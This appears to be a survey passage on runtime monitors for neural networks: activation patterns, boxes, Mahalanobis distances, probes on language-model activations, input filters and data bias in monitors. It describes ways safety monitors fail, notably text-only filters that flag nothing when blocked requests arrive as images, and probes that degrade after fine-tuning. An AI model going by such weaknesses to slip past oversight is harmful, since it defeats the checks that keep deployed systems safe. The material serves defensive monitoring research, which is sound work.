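Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive unit values and replaces negative ones with 0, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records only which units are on. It reads a layer close to the output, where a unit that is on roughly indicates that some high-level feature is present.

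For each class, the monitor stores the pattern of 1s and 0s from every training image that the network classified correctly. It compares patterns by their Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. The class's "comfort zone" contains every pattern within a distance γ of a stored one, and the monitor raises an alarm for anything outside it. For example, if the stored patterns are 11010 and 11000, a new pattern 11011 differs from the nearer one in a single position, so the monitor raises an alarm when γ is 0 but not when γ is 1.

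Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a network for MNIST digits and one for German traffic signs. For the traffic signs, they monitored only the stop-sign class and read a quarter of the layer's 84 units, chosen for their influence on the network's answer. The test images came from the same source as the training images.

| Network | γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images the network got wrong |
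|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The digit network misread only 1.19% of the images, so an alarm at γ = 2 was strong evidence of an error. But the flagged errors made up only 0.19% of all images (the product of the two percentages in that row), or about a sixth of the network's errors. At γ = 0 the monitor caught about two thirds of the errors, but nearly nine in ten of its alarms were false. A wider comfort zone makes each alarm more reliable but misses more errors.

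Cheng and colleagues store the patterns as a compressed logical formula, which in practice limits the method to around 200 units.

### Boxes

An on-off pattern doesn't record how strongly a unit is active. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead keeps the smallest and largest activation value of each unit. Together these ranges form a box, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new input's activations fall outside it.

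Suppose the monitored layer has two units, and three correctly classified pedestrians gave the activations (1, 2), (2, 3) and (1.5, 2.5). The first unit ranged from 1 to 2 and the second from 2 to 3, so the box is [1, 2] by [2, 3]. A new input with activations (1.8, 2.1) lies inside the box and passes. One with activations (4, 0) raises an alarm, because 4 is above the first range and 0 is below the second. Activations of (40, 50) would also raise an alarm. An on-off monitor would accept them, because both units are on, as they were for all three pedestrians.

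One box around widely scattered activations would contain a lot of empty space. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide each class's activations into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. An input passes if its activations fall inside any box for the predicted class. If the monitor covers several layers, the input has to pass at every layer.

A box monitor never raises an alarm on an example it was built from. It can miss an unfamiliar object, however, because the object's activations may fall inside a box by chance.

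To test the monitor, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in each of four image collections, including MNIST and the traffic signs, and then ran them on images from all the classes. A monitor that rejected answers with low softmax confidence did badly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. The boxes worked better, and checking an image took less than a millisecond. For a network trained on five MNIST classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms. The traffic-sign collection had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to stabilize, so the team used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

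A plain box gives only a yes or no. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, turned it into a score by measuring how far each activation hᵢ is from the cluster's center cᵢ, relative to the box's half-width rᵢ, and taking the largest result:

max over i of |hᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ

In the example, the center is (1.5, 2.5) and both half-widths are 0.5. A point on the edge of the box has a score of 1, while (1.8, 2.1) has a score of 0.8 and (4, 0) has a score of 5.

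Monitors that use boxes or on-off patterns can raise too many false alarms outside standard image collections. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, found this problem on a laboratory race track, where conditions such as the lighting varied slightly during the day. He calculated how far each activation could move if the values at the input or an earlier layer shifted by up to a chosen amount, and widened the accepted ranges to match. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor detected darkness, ice and a construction site about as often as before.

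Box monitors are still used. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies one to a vision system for landing aircraft, alongside two monitors that check the input.

### Distances

A box checks each unit separately, so it misses unusual combinations of values that are normal on their own. For all three pedestrians in the example, the second activation was exactly 1 higher than the first. An input with activations (1.8, 2.1) breaks this pattern, but the box accepts it.

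The Mahalanobis distance, which can also improve an autoencoder's score, takes such correlations into account. For activations h and a reference mean μ, it is

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference activations. Suppose a larger set of pedestrians has the mean (1.5, 2.5), a standard deviation of 0.4 in each unit and a correlation of 0.9 between the units. The distance is then 1.3 for (2, 3) and 3.9 for (1.8, 2.1), even though (1.8, 2.1) is closer to the mean in ordinary distance. A monitor with a threshold of 3 would flag it.

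In 2018, Lee and colleagues applied this idea to classifiers by computing a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) describe the method as one of the most effective for large image classifiers, but erratic. On one set of unfamiliar images, the FPR95 was 31.3% for one network and 58.2% for another that was slightly better at classification. They traced the difference to the assumption that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape. In networks where the method did badly, the length of the activation vector varied far more than this assumption allows. They therefore divide every vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance, which consistently improved results across 44 networks. *MahaVar* (2026) extends the method and also uses how much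 an input's distances to the class means vary.

Nearest-neighbor monitors store the reference activations and score an input by its distance to the closest ones, without assuming anything about the shape of the data. With the three original pedestrians, the distance to the single nearest neighbor is 0.5 for (1.8, 2.1) and 3.5 for (4, 0). The drawback is that the stored data grow with the reference set.

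*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) presents boxes as a compromise between these methods, because they follow the data more flexibly than one bell curve per class and take up less room than a full set of examples. Its monitor draws boxes across many layers and counts how many values fall outside their ranges, using the predicted class's box with the lowest count. For networks without convolutional layers, it forms the clusters using the Hamming distance between on-off patterns, so it combines the ideas of both founding papers.

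These monitors are much better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs than at catching errors on familiar ones. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) set their thresholds so that 10% of correctly classified familiar images raised an alarm. Their basic monitor gives each unit a range covering about 95% of its reference values and counts how many units stay in range. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 10.8% of misclassified familiar images, barely above the 10% false alarm rate. Using separate ranges for each cluster raised this to 21.7%, and a version based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged 24.2%. On traffic signs, using separate ranges raised the figure from 41.1% to 49.9%.

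### Probes

The methods above need only examples of normal operation. A probe also needs examples of what to flag, and it uses labels to learn which activations distinguish the two. Probes are now common for language models, where the aim is often to detect a particular kind of content, such as a harmful request.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes activations for each token at every layer. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average the activations at one layer over all the tokens in a prompt to get a single vector z. A linear probe then computes

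s = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_D z_D

and converts s into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to fit prompts labeled harmful or harmless, using the same loss as for a classifier of labeled inputs. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computing cost, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, point out.

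A linear probe adds up the evidence from each activation separately. Oldfield and colleagues extend it with products of activations, such as z₁z₂, so that it can also use combinations. They trained both versions on about 87,000 labeled examples and measured F1, which balances precision against the share of harmful prompts caught. For one model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the linear probe scored 97.8 on prompts held back from the training collection but 88.0 on test prompts from a different set. The extended version scored 88.9 on the same test prompts, so adding products gained 0.9 points, much less than the 9.8 points the linear probe lost when the prompts changed.

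Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short harmful passage, because ten harmful tokens in a prompt of 1,000 get only 1% of the weight. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which is designed to detect attempts at hacking and instead gives a score after every token. The probe reads 5,120 activations per token at one layer, reduces them to 64 features and uses these to update a running memory of 128 numbers, so each score also reflects the earlier conversation.

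Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on more than a million labeled sections of conversations. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. On the test data, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful sections and flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations. In a separate comparison, probes trained with one label per conversation were slightly better at ranking whole conversations than probes trained with section labels, but much worse at locating the harmful part.

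### What a layer discards

An activation monitor can use only the information that reaches its layer. Suppose a unit detects an edge between two neighboring pixels by computing max(0, x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are their brightnesses. The inputs (3, 1) and (103, 101) both give 2, so a monitor that reads only this unit cannot distinguish them. An input monitor can, because their mean brightnesses are 2 and 102. The unit also gives 0 whenever the second pixel is at least as bright as the first, so the activation monitor cannot distinguish any of those inputs from one another either.

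Reading more units helps only if one of them still carries the missing information. If two inputs produce identical activations across a whole layer, and the rest of the network depends only on that layer, the network gives both the same answer. A monitor that reads activations from that layer or later cannot distinguish the two inputs, even if the answer is right for one and wrong for the other.

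Müller and Hein describe a milder loss in real networks. Images of a single color vary so little that they often produce small activations, which the Mahalanobis score rates as normal in many networks. Pixel density models also assigned high likelihoods to such images. One of the simplest input monitors, which measures the average difference between neighboring pixels, would catch them because that difference is zero.

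### What the monitor needs and how to choose a layer

The team must be able to read the chosen layer while the network runs, so Henzinger and colleagues say their method is not "black-box ready", meaning that it does not work when only the network's outputs are available. The team must also run reference data through the network, and do so again if the network changes. Finally, it must choose which layer to read, and researchers have not found a general rule for this.

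The founding papers used layers near the output, on the assumption that inputs of the same class produce similar activations there. Lee and colleagues used both early and late layers, but Müller and Hein report that researchers have since switched to only the features just before the class scores. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, tested this choice on seven types of image network. They passed each layer's activations through the network's final step and used the resulting confidence as the score. The last layer was usually the best single layer, but averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers often did better. For one version of CLIP, combining layers lowered the average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%, although results worsened on one of the four sets of unfamiliar images. Networks trained only to classify labeled images gained little.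 The best combination also differed between collections of familiar images.

How well a layer works for detection also depends on the kind of change in the input. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) compares layers on images with 15 types of corruption. Noise harmed detection more at the deeper layers, while motion blur and changes in brightness harmed it more at the earlier ones. Combining the layers gave better and steadier results than any single layer.

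Choosing a layer is especially hard for monitors that have to catch unforeseen inputs, because the team has no examples of those inputs to test the layers on. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measures how well the best hidden layer could do, but it identifies that layer using advance knowledge of which inputs are unfamiliar (an "oracle").

A team training a probe has labeled examples, so it can compare layers directly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tries all 32 layers of a model and takes the earliest one with the highest AUROC in cross-validation on the training data. Alfano and colleagues tried six probe designs at three layers, and found that three designs worked best at one layer and the other three at another.

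The choice of layer makes little difference for some concepts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares layers for three concepts, including truthfulness and sentiment, in three language models. The AUROC at the layer used in the main experiments was never more than 0.006 below that of the best layer. The differences were larger in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), where probes predicted whether a model needed an outside tool to answer. The middle layer did better than the last in four of six models and worse in the other two, with gaps of up to 0.028. Joining the activations of all layers gave the best result in every model, but the probe then has to read every layer.

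In a language model, a probe can also be limited to certain tokens. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, looked for a way to choose both the layer and the tokens without labels. They trained probes to predict a language model's next move as it navigated a grid, and measured how strongly the activations at each layer and token favored direction words such as "left". For one model, probe accuracy was 0.800 at the layer with the strongest signal and 0.818 at the best layer. Choosing the layer by signal was not clearly better than taking a middle layer. The choice of tokens made a bigger difference, with accuracy at every layer of that model 0.12 to 0.16 higher on tokens with a strong signal than on random ones.

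## Why input monitors are easier to apply

A team can build an input monitor without choosing a layer or running reference data through the monitored network, which saves work. Input monitors may also be easier to apply in several separate ways. The team may be able to do without access to the network's internals, leave the network unchanged, work separately from the people who built it, stop a bad input early, and keep the same monitor when the network changes. Activation monitors share some of these advantages, and others are smaller than they first appear.

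### Access to the network

Access matters most to a company that builds a product on another company's model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which is about investigating AI systems after an incident, gives the example of a financial advice firm whose assistant runs on another company's language model. The firm has its own prompts and logs, the documents the assistant looks up and a record of its actions, but not the model's weights or training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the most common position in practice. The firm can put a filter in front of the model, but it cannot read activations unless the provider supplies them.

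Researchers sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels, though they draw the lines differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the advice firm's position grey-box and reserve white-box for those who hold the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define black-box access as sending queries and reading the outputs, and they include some internal values, such as activations, in grey-box access. An activation monitor therefore needs white-box access under the first definition and at least grey-box access under the second. An input monitor needs less than black-box access under either, because it can score a prompt without querying the model.

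Developers have reasons to keep activations private. Charnock and colleagues list tampering, reverse engineering and theft of the weights among the risks of deeper access. They note that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design. As one remedy, they discuss an interface that lets outsiders run certain analyses without receiving the model itself. A provider could in principle run a customer's probe through such an interface.

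Companies that build their own models do not face this obstacle. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put probes into the public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The advice firm's lack of access also limits its input monitor. Many input monitors learn what is normal from the monitored network's training set, which the firm does not have either. It can use its own past traffic instead, but then the monitor learns what is normal for the firm's customers, and the model may have learned from very different data. Schotschneider and colleagues point out that output monitors need neither the hidden layers nor the training data, so an output monitor can suit the firm just as well as an input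 monitor.

### An unchanged network and a separate team

Changing a network that has passed safety approval can mean testing and approving it again. Schotschneider and colleagues point out that a monitor running alongside the network preserves its certification and avoids retraining. But they say this about input, activation and output monitors alike, so input monitors have this advantage only over monitors built into the network.

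In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues warned that training the main language model to detect harmful requests as well as answer users could harm its performance and make it harder to patch. A probe avoids both problems because it leaves the model's weights alone, but the software that runs the model must be changed to pass the chosen layer's values to the probe.

Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that training the network and its monitor together can improve performance on a specific task. But they see value in giving the monitor to a separate team, because a mix of data scientists and safety engineers is better placed to avoid a shared bias. This argument also supports any other monitor that a team can add later.

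Input monitors need less coordination than activation monitors. A team that has the reference data and knows the input format can start on an input monitor before the network is finished, while a team building an activation monitor has to wait for a trained network. An input monitor that learns from the network's past failures also has to wait, since someone must first run the network and record where it fails.

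### Stopping an input early

An input monitor can reject an input before the network processes it. Ferreira and colleagues describe this for camera images. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes it for language models, where a prompt the filter blocks never reaches the model. An activation monitor can't work until the network has run at least as far as the layer the monitor reads.

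For safety, the alarm usually only has to come before a person or system acts on the answer. An activation monitor on the road classifier can raise the alarm before the car brakes or steers. A probe can score a prompt before a language model starts its reply. Kramár and colleagues describe stepping in at this point instead of letting the model continue.

Early rejection saves little computing when rejections are rare. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic. A filter that refused the same share of queries before the model ran would save five model runs per 10,000 queries, but it would delay the other 9,995.

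A team can avoid the wait by running the filter and the model at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues noted in 2025 that small separate classifiers can finish this way without delaying the first word of the reply. But the model then starts processing the prompt before the filter gives its result, so the team has to choose between stopping the input before that point and answering quickly.

### Receiving everything the network receives

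An input monitor protects only against problems in the data it receives. If a car's network combines a camera with a laser scanner, a monitor that reads only the camera image will miss a fault in the scanner. A language model's input can include the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and the results of other programs. A filter that reads only the user's latest message does not check most of this input.

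Zhang and colleagues found that text-only filters flagged nothing when requests they normally blocked arrived as images, while a filter that could also read images was unaffected. The text-only filters failed because the images never reached them, not because they were inaccurate on text.

A separate image filter would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a front door with a neighbor's name on it and asks, "How do I open this without the key?" The question and the photograph are each ordinary, but together they suggest a burglary. To catch such a request, the monitor has to interpret text and images together, which makes it more like the monitored model and more expensive to run.

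An activation monitor has the advantage that the team does not need to connect it to each source of data, since anything that affects the network's answer must pass through the network's layers. But the relevant detail may be missing at the chosen layer, and a probe trained only on text prompts may fail to recognize the same request in a photograph.

### After an update

Companies often change a network after they deploy it. These changes don't affect an input monitor's scores, which depend only on the inputs. An activation monitor still runs if the monitored layer stays the same size, but its scores may no longer mean the same thing.

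Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this happens. He trained linear probes on two language models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and left the probes unchanged while he updated the models in twelve ways. He trained the probes at six layers for four tasks, such as detecting harmful requests and detecting personal information. This gave 2,520 combinations of probe and update.

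Some of the updates quantized the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run. The others fine-tuned it, which means training it further on new examples. Duan fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that learns a small correction to the weights. A company can keep the correction separate or merge it into the weights. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model.

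| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning pushed about one in seven probes below an AUROC of 0.70, the level under which Duan considered a probe unusable. The losses varied widely by task. Across all the updates, 57% of the personal-information probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. Small drops in AUROC could also come with larger practical losses. For the harmful-request probes, the median drop in AUROC was only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests they caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

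A small example shows how a probe can fail even though the model still distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. Suppose a layer has two units. Before the update, harmful prompts give activations of (3, 1) and harmless ones give (1, 1), so the probe learns the score

s = h₁ − 2

which is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. After fine-tuning, harmful prompts give (2, 3) and harmless ones give (2, 1). The difference between them has moved to the second unit, and the old probe gives both a score of 0.

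The team can repair this probe without new labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and looks for a rule that turns each new pair of activations back into the old pair. Here, the old first value equals the new second value, and the old second value is half the new first value. This rule turns (2, 3) into (3, 1) and (2, 1) into (1, 1), so the old probe works again.

Duan tried this kind of repair in 216 cases. In 105 of them, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need it, and the repair succeeded in all of the other 111. He counted recovering half of the lost AUROC as success, which is a fairly loose standard, but recovery was often almost complete. For example, the AUROC of the personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

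To make the repair, the team must still know that the model has been updated and have the old model or a record of its activations. Duan also tested only updates that kept the model's architecture, so the results do not show that a probe could be transferred to an entirely new model. A team can easily transfer a text filter, and Duan describes such filters as "easier to reuse across models".

Reusing an input monitor has its own risk, because an update can change which inputs the network gets wrong. Suppose the road classifier fails in fog, so the team chooses a monitor that flags fog. The team then retrains the classifier on foggy images, and the new version handles fog well but does worse when the sun is low. The old monitor's fog alarms are now all false, and it misses the new errors. Such changes are plausible, since even two networks trained on the same data can learn different things.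 Duan's experiments covered only probes, so they do not show how often this happens with input monitors.

The risk is smaller for a filter that looks for harmful requests. A request for help with a burglary is harmful whichever model receives it, so the filter's labels stay valid. But if an update lets the model accept images, a text-only filter can miss harmful requests made through them. A firm that relies on another company's model may not know when to check for this, because providers sometimes update models silently, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn.

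Alarm thresholds also need checking when the tasks change, even if the model stays the same. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds meant to give false alarms in at most 10% of cases for an AI agent that used other software. On new tasks with the same model, an activation monitor gave false alarms in 18.7% of cases, and a monitor that used only the visible text and details of the task gave them in 20.0%.

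Gao also calculates how much data a new threshold needs. If the true false alarm rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 59 independent harmless cases would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A team needs at least 59 such cases to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. After a model update, a team using an activation monitor must run these cases through the updated network to get new scores. An input monitor's scores stay the same, although its team must still check whether the updated network makes different mistakes.

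### When independence is enough

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that an input monitor's independence makes the engineering easier but anticipating where a particular network will fail harder. They recommend relying on input monitoring when the system has a clearly defined operating domain (the conditions it is designed for, such as motorways in dry daylight) and the network is reliable within that domain.

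A hypothetical example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 images fall outside the domain. The monitor flags 95% of these, and the network gets 40 of the other 100 wrong. If the network also gets 0.1% of the 98,000 images inside the domain wrong, that adds 98 errors the monitor is not designed to catch. An error rate of 1% would add 980 instead, and even a monitor that recognized the domain perfectly would then remove only 40 of the 1,020 remaining errors. When these conditions do not hold, Ferreira and colleagues recommend a monitor tailored to the network.

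### Computing cost

Input monitors are often more expensive for language models. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every request with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of running the service. A probe avoids most of this expense by reusing the main model's activations. In their tests, probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model monitor.

The amount of arithmetic explains the difference. A linear probe needs about two operations per activation, a multiplication and an addition. *Constitutional Classifiers++* considers a probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. For every token, it needs

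2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations

A separate language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for every token. Even a small one with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. The main model in this example has 27 billion parameters and needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the separate model would add about 15% to the computation.

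Smaller classifiers narrow the gap. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues compared several ways of checking prompts and reported how much computation each used as a share of the main model's. They marked some figures as illustrative because the real ones would reveal confidential details of the model.

| Monitor | Added computing |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, four sizes | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% |
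| Probe that averages over tokens | 0.1% (illustrative) |
| Probe that reads the end of an added question | 3% |
| Copy of the main model's last layer, retrained as a classifier | 4.25% (illustrative) |

The probe with the added question uses more compute than the two smallest separate classifiers. The main model has to process that question, about whether the prompt is harmful, before the probe can read the result. This can also delay the reply.

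Monitoring has become much cheaper in deployed systems. Anthropic reports that its first set of separate classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, while the newer system adds about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* breaks down the change by setting the cost of the earlier system at 100. A more thorough classifier, which read prompts and replies together, raised the cost to 150. More efficient software, newer models and a cheap classifier that screened the traffic first then lowered it to 27.8, without any probes. Using a probe for the first check reduced it further, to 3.5. Much of the saving therefore came from better engineering of the separate classifiers. All of these systems examined replies as well as prompts, so a filter for prompts alone would cost less than these figures suggest.

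For cameras and sensors, an input monitor can need less computing than an activation monitor. Measuring an image's mean brightness takes about one addition per pixel. Schotschneider and colleagues find that activation monitors often need a lot of computing power, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that a layer may produce too many values for a system with limited hardware to check in real time. However, some activation monitors, such as box monitors, are fast, and an input monitor built on a large encoder such as CLIP could need more computing than the road classifier itself.

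Probes can also be expensive to train. Kramár and colleagues found that including very long prompts, of up to a million tokens, made training 22 times as expensive as using short prompts alone. The activations were too large to load into memory all at once. With 4,096 activations per token at two bytes each, a single layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes, while the text takes up a few megabytes. New probe designs achieved a similar error rate when trained only on short prompts.

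Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk so that a team can try many probe designs without running the model again. This is practical for a probe that reads one layer, but the storage needed grows with each added layer.

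## How bias in the data enters an input monitor

The independence that makes input monitors easy to apply also leaves them reliant on their reference data. The argument that bias in those data leads to misplaced alarms has three steps:

1. What an input monitor treats as normal or acceptable comes from its reference data.
2. The reference data misrepresent the inputs the monitor meets in use.
3. The monitor therefore raises alarms on inputs the network handles well, or accepts inputs the network gets wrong.

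The first premise holds for every monitor fitted to examples. The second is almost always true to some degree. As Ferreira and colleagues point out, training data cover only a small part of what can happen, so they tend to contain too few examples of rare conditions. A monitor fitted to Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities, can reject ordinary road scenes from India.

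The conclusion also assumes that the faults in the data do not match the network's weaknesses. If the network was trained on the same images as the monitor, it may also perform badly on inputs that are rare in them, in which case an alarm on a rare input is useful. The alarms are misplaced when the network performs well on inputs that are rare in the reference data, or fails on inputs that are common in it.

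A monitor can learn the wrong thing from its training data in several ways. With coverage bias, some legitimate kinds of input are rare or missing. With label bias, the labels are systematically wrong for some kinds of input. The monitor can also learn a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in use. Even with good data, the monitor may learn different features than the network it monitors does.

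### Daytime data and night images

Suppose a team fits a brightness monitor to road images, 95% of them taken by day and 5% at night. The mean brightness of an image varies around 100 by day and around 40 at night, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The team describes all the images with one bell curve. Its mean is

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = 97

and its variance combines the spread within each group with the gap of 60 between the groups:

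10² + 0.95 × 0.05 × 60² = 271

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, about 16.5. If the monitor raises an alarm for images more than two standard deviations from the mean, it accepts images with a brightness between about 64 and 130.

| Images | Share that raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| Day | 0.2% |
| Night | 99% |
| All reference images (5% night) | 5% |
| All images in use (40% night) | 40% |

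An overall test on reference images would not reveal the problem, because a team would expect an alarm rate of about 5% from a threshold of two standard deviations. But if 40% of the inputs in use are night images, about 40% of all inputs raise an alarm. If the network gets only 2% of night images wrong, perhaps because its own training set contained many more of them, about 98% of the night alarms are false. If it gets most night images wrong, most of these alarms are justified. The monitor cannot distinguish the two situations.

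The crude bell curve causes only part of the bias. Suppose the monitor used the exact density of the reference images, with one peak for day and one for night, and flagged the 5% with the lowest density. It would still flag about 73% of night images and only 1.4% of day images. The night peak is one nineteenth as high as the day peak, so even the most typical night image has a density as low as that of a day image 2.4 standard deviations from the daytime average.

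*FairOD* (2020) describes the same problem in systems that search for fraud or crime by looking for unusual people. These systems can flag members of a group because the group is a statistical minority, even when membership is no sign of wrongdoing.

### Rare groups in medical scans

Hospitals record their patients' age and sex, so medical scans provide some of the best measurements of coverage bias. The detectors tested on these scans look for disease instead of monitoring a network, but they score inputs the same way many input monitors do. Researchers fit the detectors to healthy scans, and the detectors then flag whatever looks unusual.

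Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, trained autoencoders on healthy chest X-rays from three public collections. They varied the share of a group, such as women, from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of X-rays fixed. As a group's share fell, its anomaly scores and false alarm rate rose. Detection performance changed almost linearly with the group's share, so the results at 0% and 100% predicted those in between with an average error below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they varied the racial mix, the effect was much weaker for White patients.

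They measured performance with a variant of AUROC that compares all diseased patients with the healthy patients in one group. An ordinary AUROC, calculated separately for each group, did not show the effect because it compares a group's patients only with one another. It stays the same if every score in the group rises by the same amount, but with one threshold for everybody, that rise still causes more false alarms in that group.

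Training on equal numbers of X-rays from men and women did not produce equal results for the two sexes. In one collection, the measure was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. In two of the collections, the results were most equal when women supplied 70% or 80% of the training X-rays, and in the third, when women supplied all of them. Meissen and colleagues suggest that some groups are harder for a model to represent. They also warn that the test labels may contain errors, because software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports.

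Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, found similar gaps in brain scans. They fitted six methods to about 3,000 scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89, taken on six scanners. On a separate set of scans from healthy people, all six methods wrongly marked more tissue as abnormal in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. False alarms were generally most common on scans from 1.5-tesla machines. The training data contained few such scans, but their image quality was also lower, so their scarcity may not be the only cause.

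The effect of a group's small size also depends on the scoring rule. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two groups of 1,000 people with the same share of true outliers, then randomly removed up to about 80% of one group. An autoencoder flagged the smaller group too often, because errors on its few members counted for little during training. Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density around each point with the density around its neighbors, flagged the smaller group less often and raised more false alarms on the larger one.

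Ding and colleagues conclude that the scoring rule can also contribute to such bias. Groups can naturally differ in how much their members vary or in how many distinct subgroups they contain, and a scoring rule can count these differences as abnormal even when the sampling is fair.

### Faults that pass as normal

Reference data can also cause misses. Suppose a faulty camera took some of the daytime images in the brightness example, and the brightness of these images varies around 60 instead of 100, again with a standard deviation of 10. They are so dark that annotators overlooked pedestrians and labeled the images "clear road". The network learned from these labels and now makes the same mistake.

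If the dark images make up 1% of the reference data, the bell curve has a mean of 99.6 and a standard deviation of 10.8. The monitor raises an alarm below about 78 and catches 96% of the dark images. If they make up 20%, the mean falls to 92 and the standard deviation rises to 18.9, so the lower limit drops to about 54 and the monitor catches only 28% of them. As the fault becomes more common in the shared data, the network learns the wrong answer more thoroughly and the monitor becomes more likely to accept the faulty images.

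Ding and colleagues discuss a related effect called masking, in which clustered outliers hide one another. In their simulation, Local Outlier Factor was worse at finding clustered outliers in the group they had thinned out. A monitor fitted to a separate, carefully checked set of images would not learn the camera fault as normal, but many teams reuse the network's training set.

### Unrepresentative examples of faults

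A team might try to fix such misses by giving the monitor labeled examples of faults. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) tested what happens when the examples cover only one kind of fault. They treated one class of data as normal and trained pairs of detectors, one on normal data alone and the other on normal data plus a single class of anomalies. They set the threshold to give a fixed false alarm rate and compared the detectors' recall, the share of anomalies caught, on every other class. They did this for several types of detector and three datasets.

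In a dataset on the misuse of cellular radio frequencies, adding examples of one anomaly to the training data raised recall from almost 0 to more than 93% on that anomaly and a similar one. Recall fell by more than 50% on two dissimilar anomalies. A team that tested the detector only on anomalies like the one used in training would miss this drop.

Not every set of examples did such damage. One test used clothing pictures, with tops as the normal class. Adding shirts to the training data as anomalies helped the detector catch pullovers, but recall on dissimilar items such as boots stayed the same or fell sharply. Adding sneakers instead improved recall on sandals, boots and bags and left it about the same on the remaining classes. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies resembling normal data force larger changes in the scoring rule. Training on a mixture of shirts and sneakers improved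 recall on most classes but still reduced it on trousers.

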